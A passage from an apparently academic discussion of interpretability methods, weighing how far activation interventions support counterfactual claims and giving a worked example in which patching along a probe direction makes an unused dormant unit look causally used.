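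Joshi and colleagues call such counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for changes that a researcher can specify exactly, because she can rerun the prompt with the altered numbers and observe the result. Mueller's own earlier paper describes this as an advantage of studying networks. It is harder to show that the altered numbers amount to "the same activation, but with the request recognised as harmful", which requires something like Harding's conditions.

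*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that a reported effect is only an average over the population of interventions the researcher chose to run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) holds that ablating a feature suggests whether it is necessary on a distribution of inputs, while adding the feature suggests whether it is sufficient in a context. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that results also depend on choices that papers often leave unstated, such as whether the replacement value is zero, an average or a sample from another input.

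The same paper cites work by Makelov and colleagues on how an intervention can make unused information look used. Suppose one unit is 1 for past-tense sentences and 0 otherwise, and later layers ignore it. A second unit is 0 on every real input, but later layers would respond if it changed. A probe that adds the two units together detects tense perfectly. If a researcher copies the component of a past-tense activation along the probe's direction into the activation for a present-tense sentence, both units go from 0 to 0.5 and the output changes. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses the tense information, when the output changed only because the intervention made the second unit nonzero, which never happens on real inputs.
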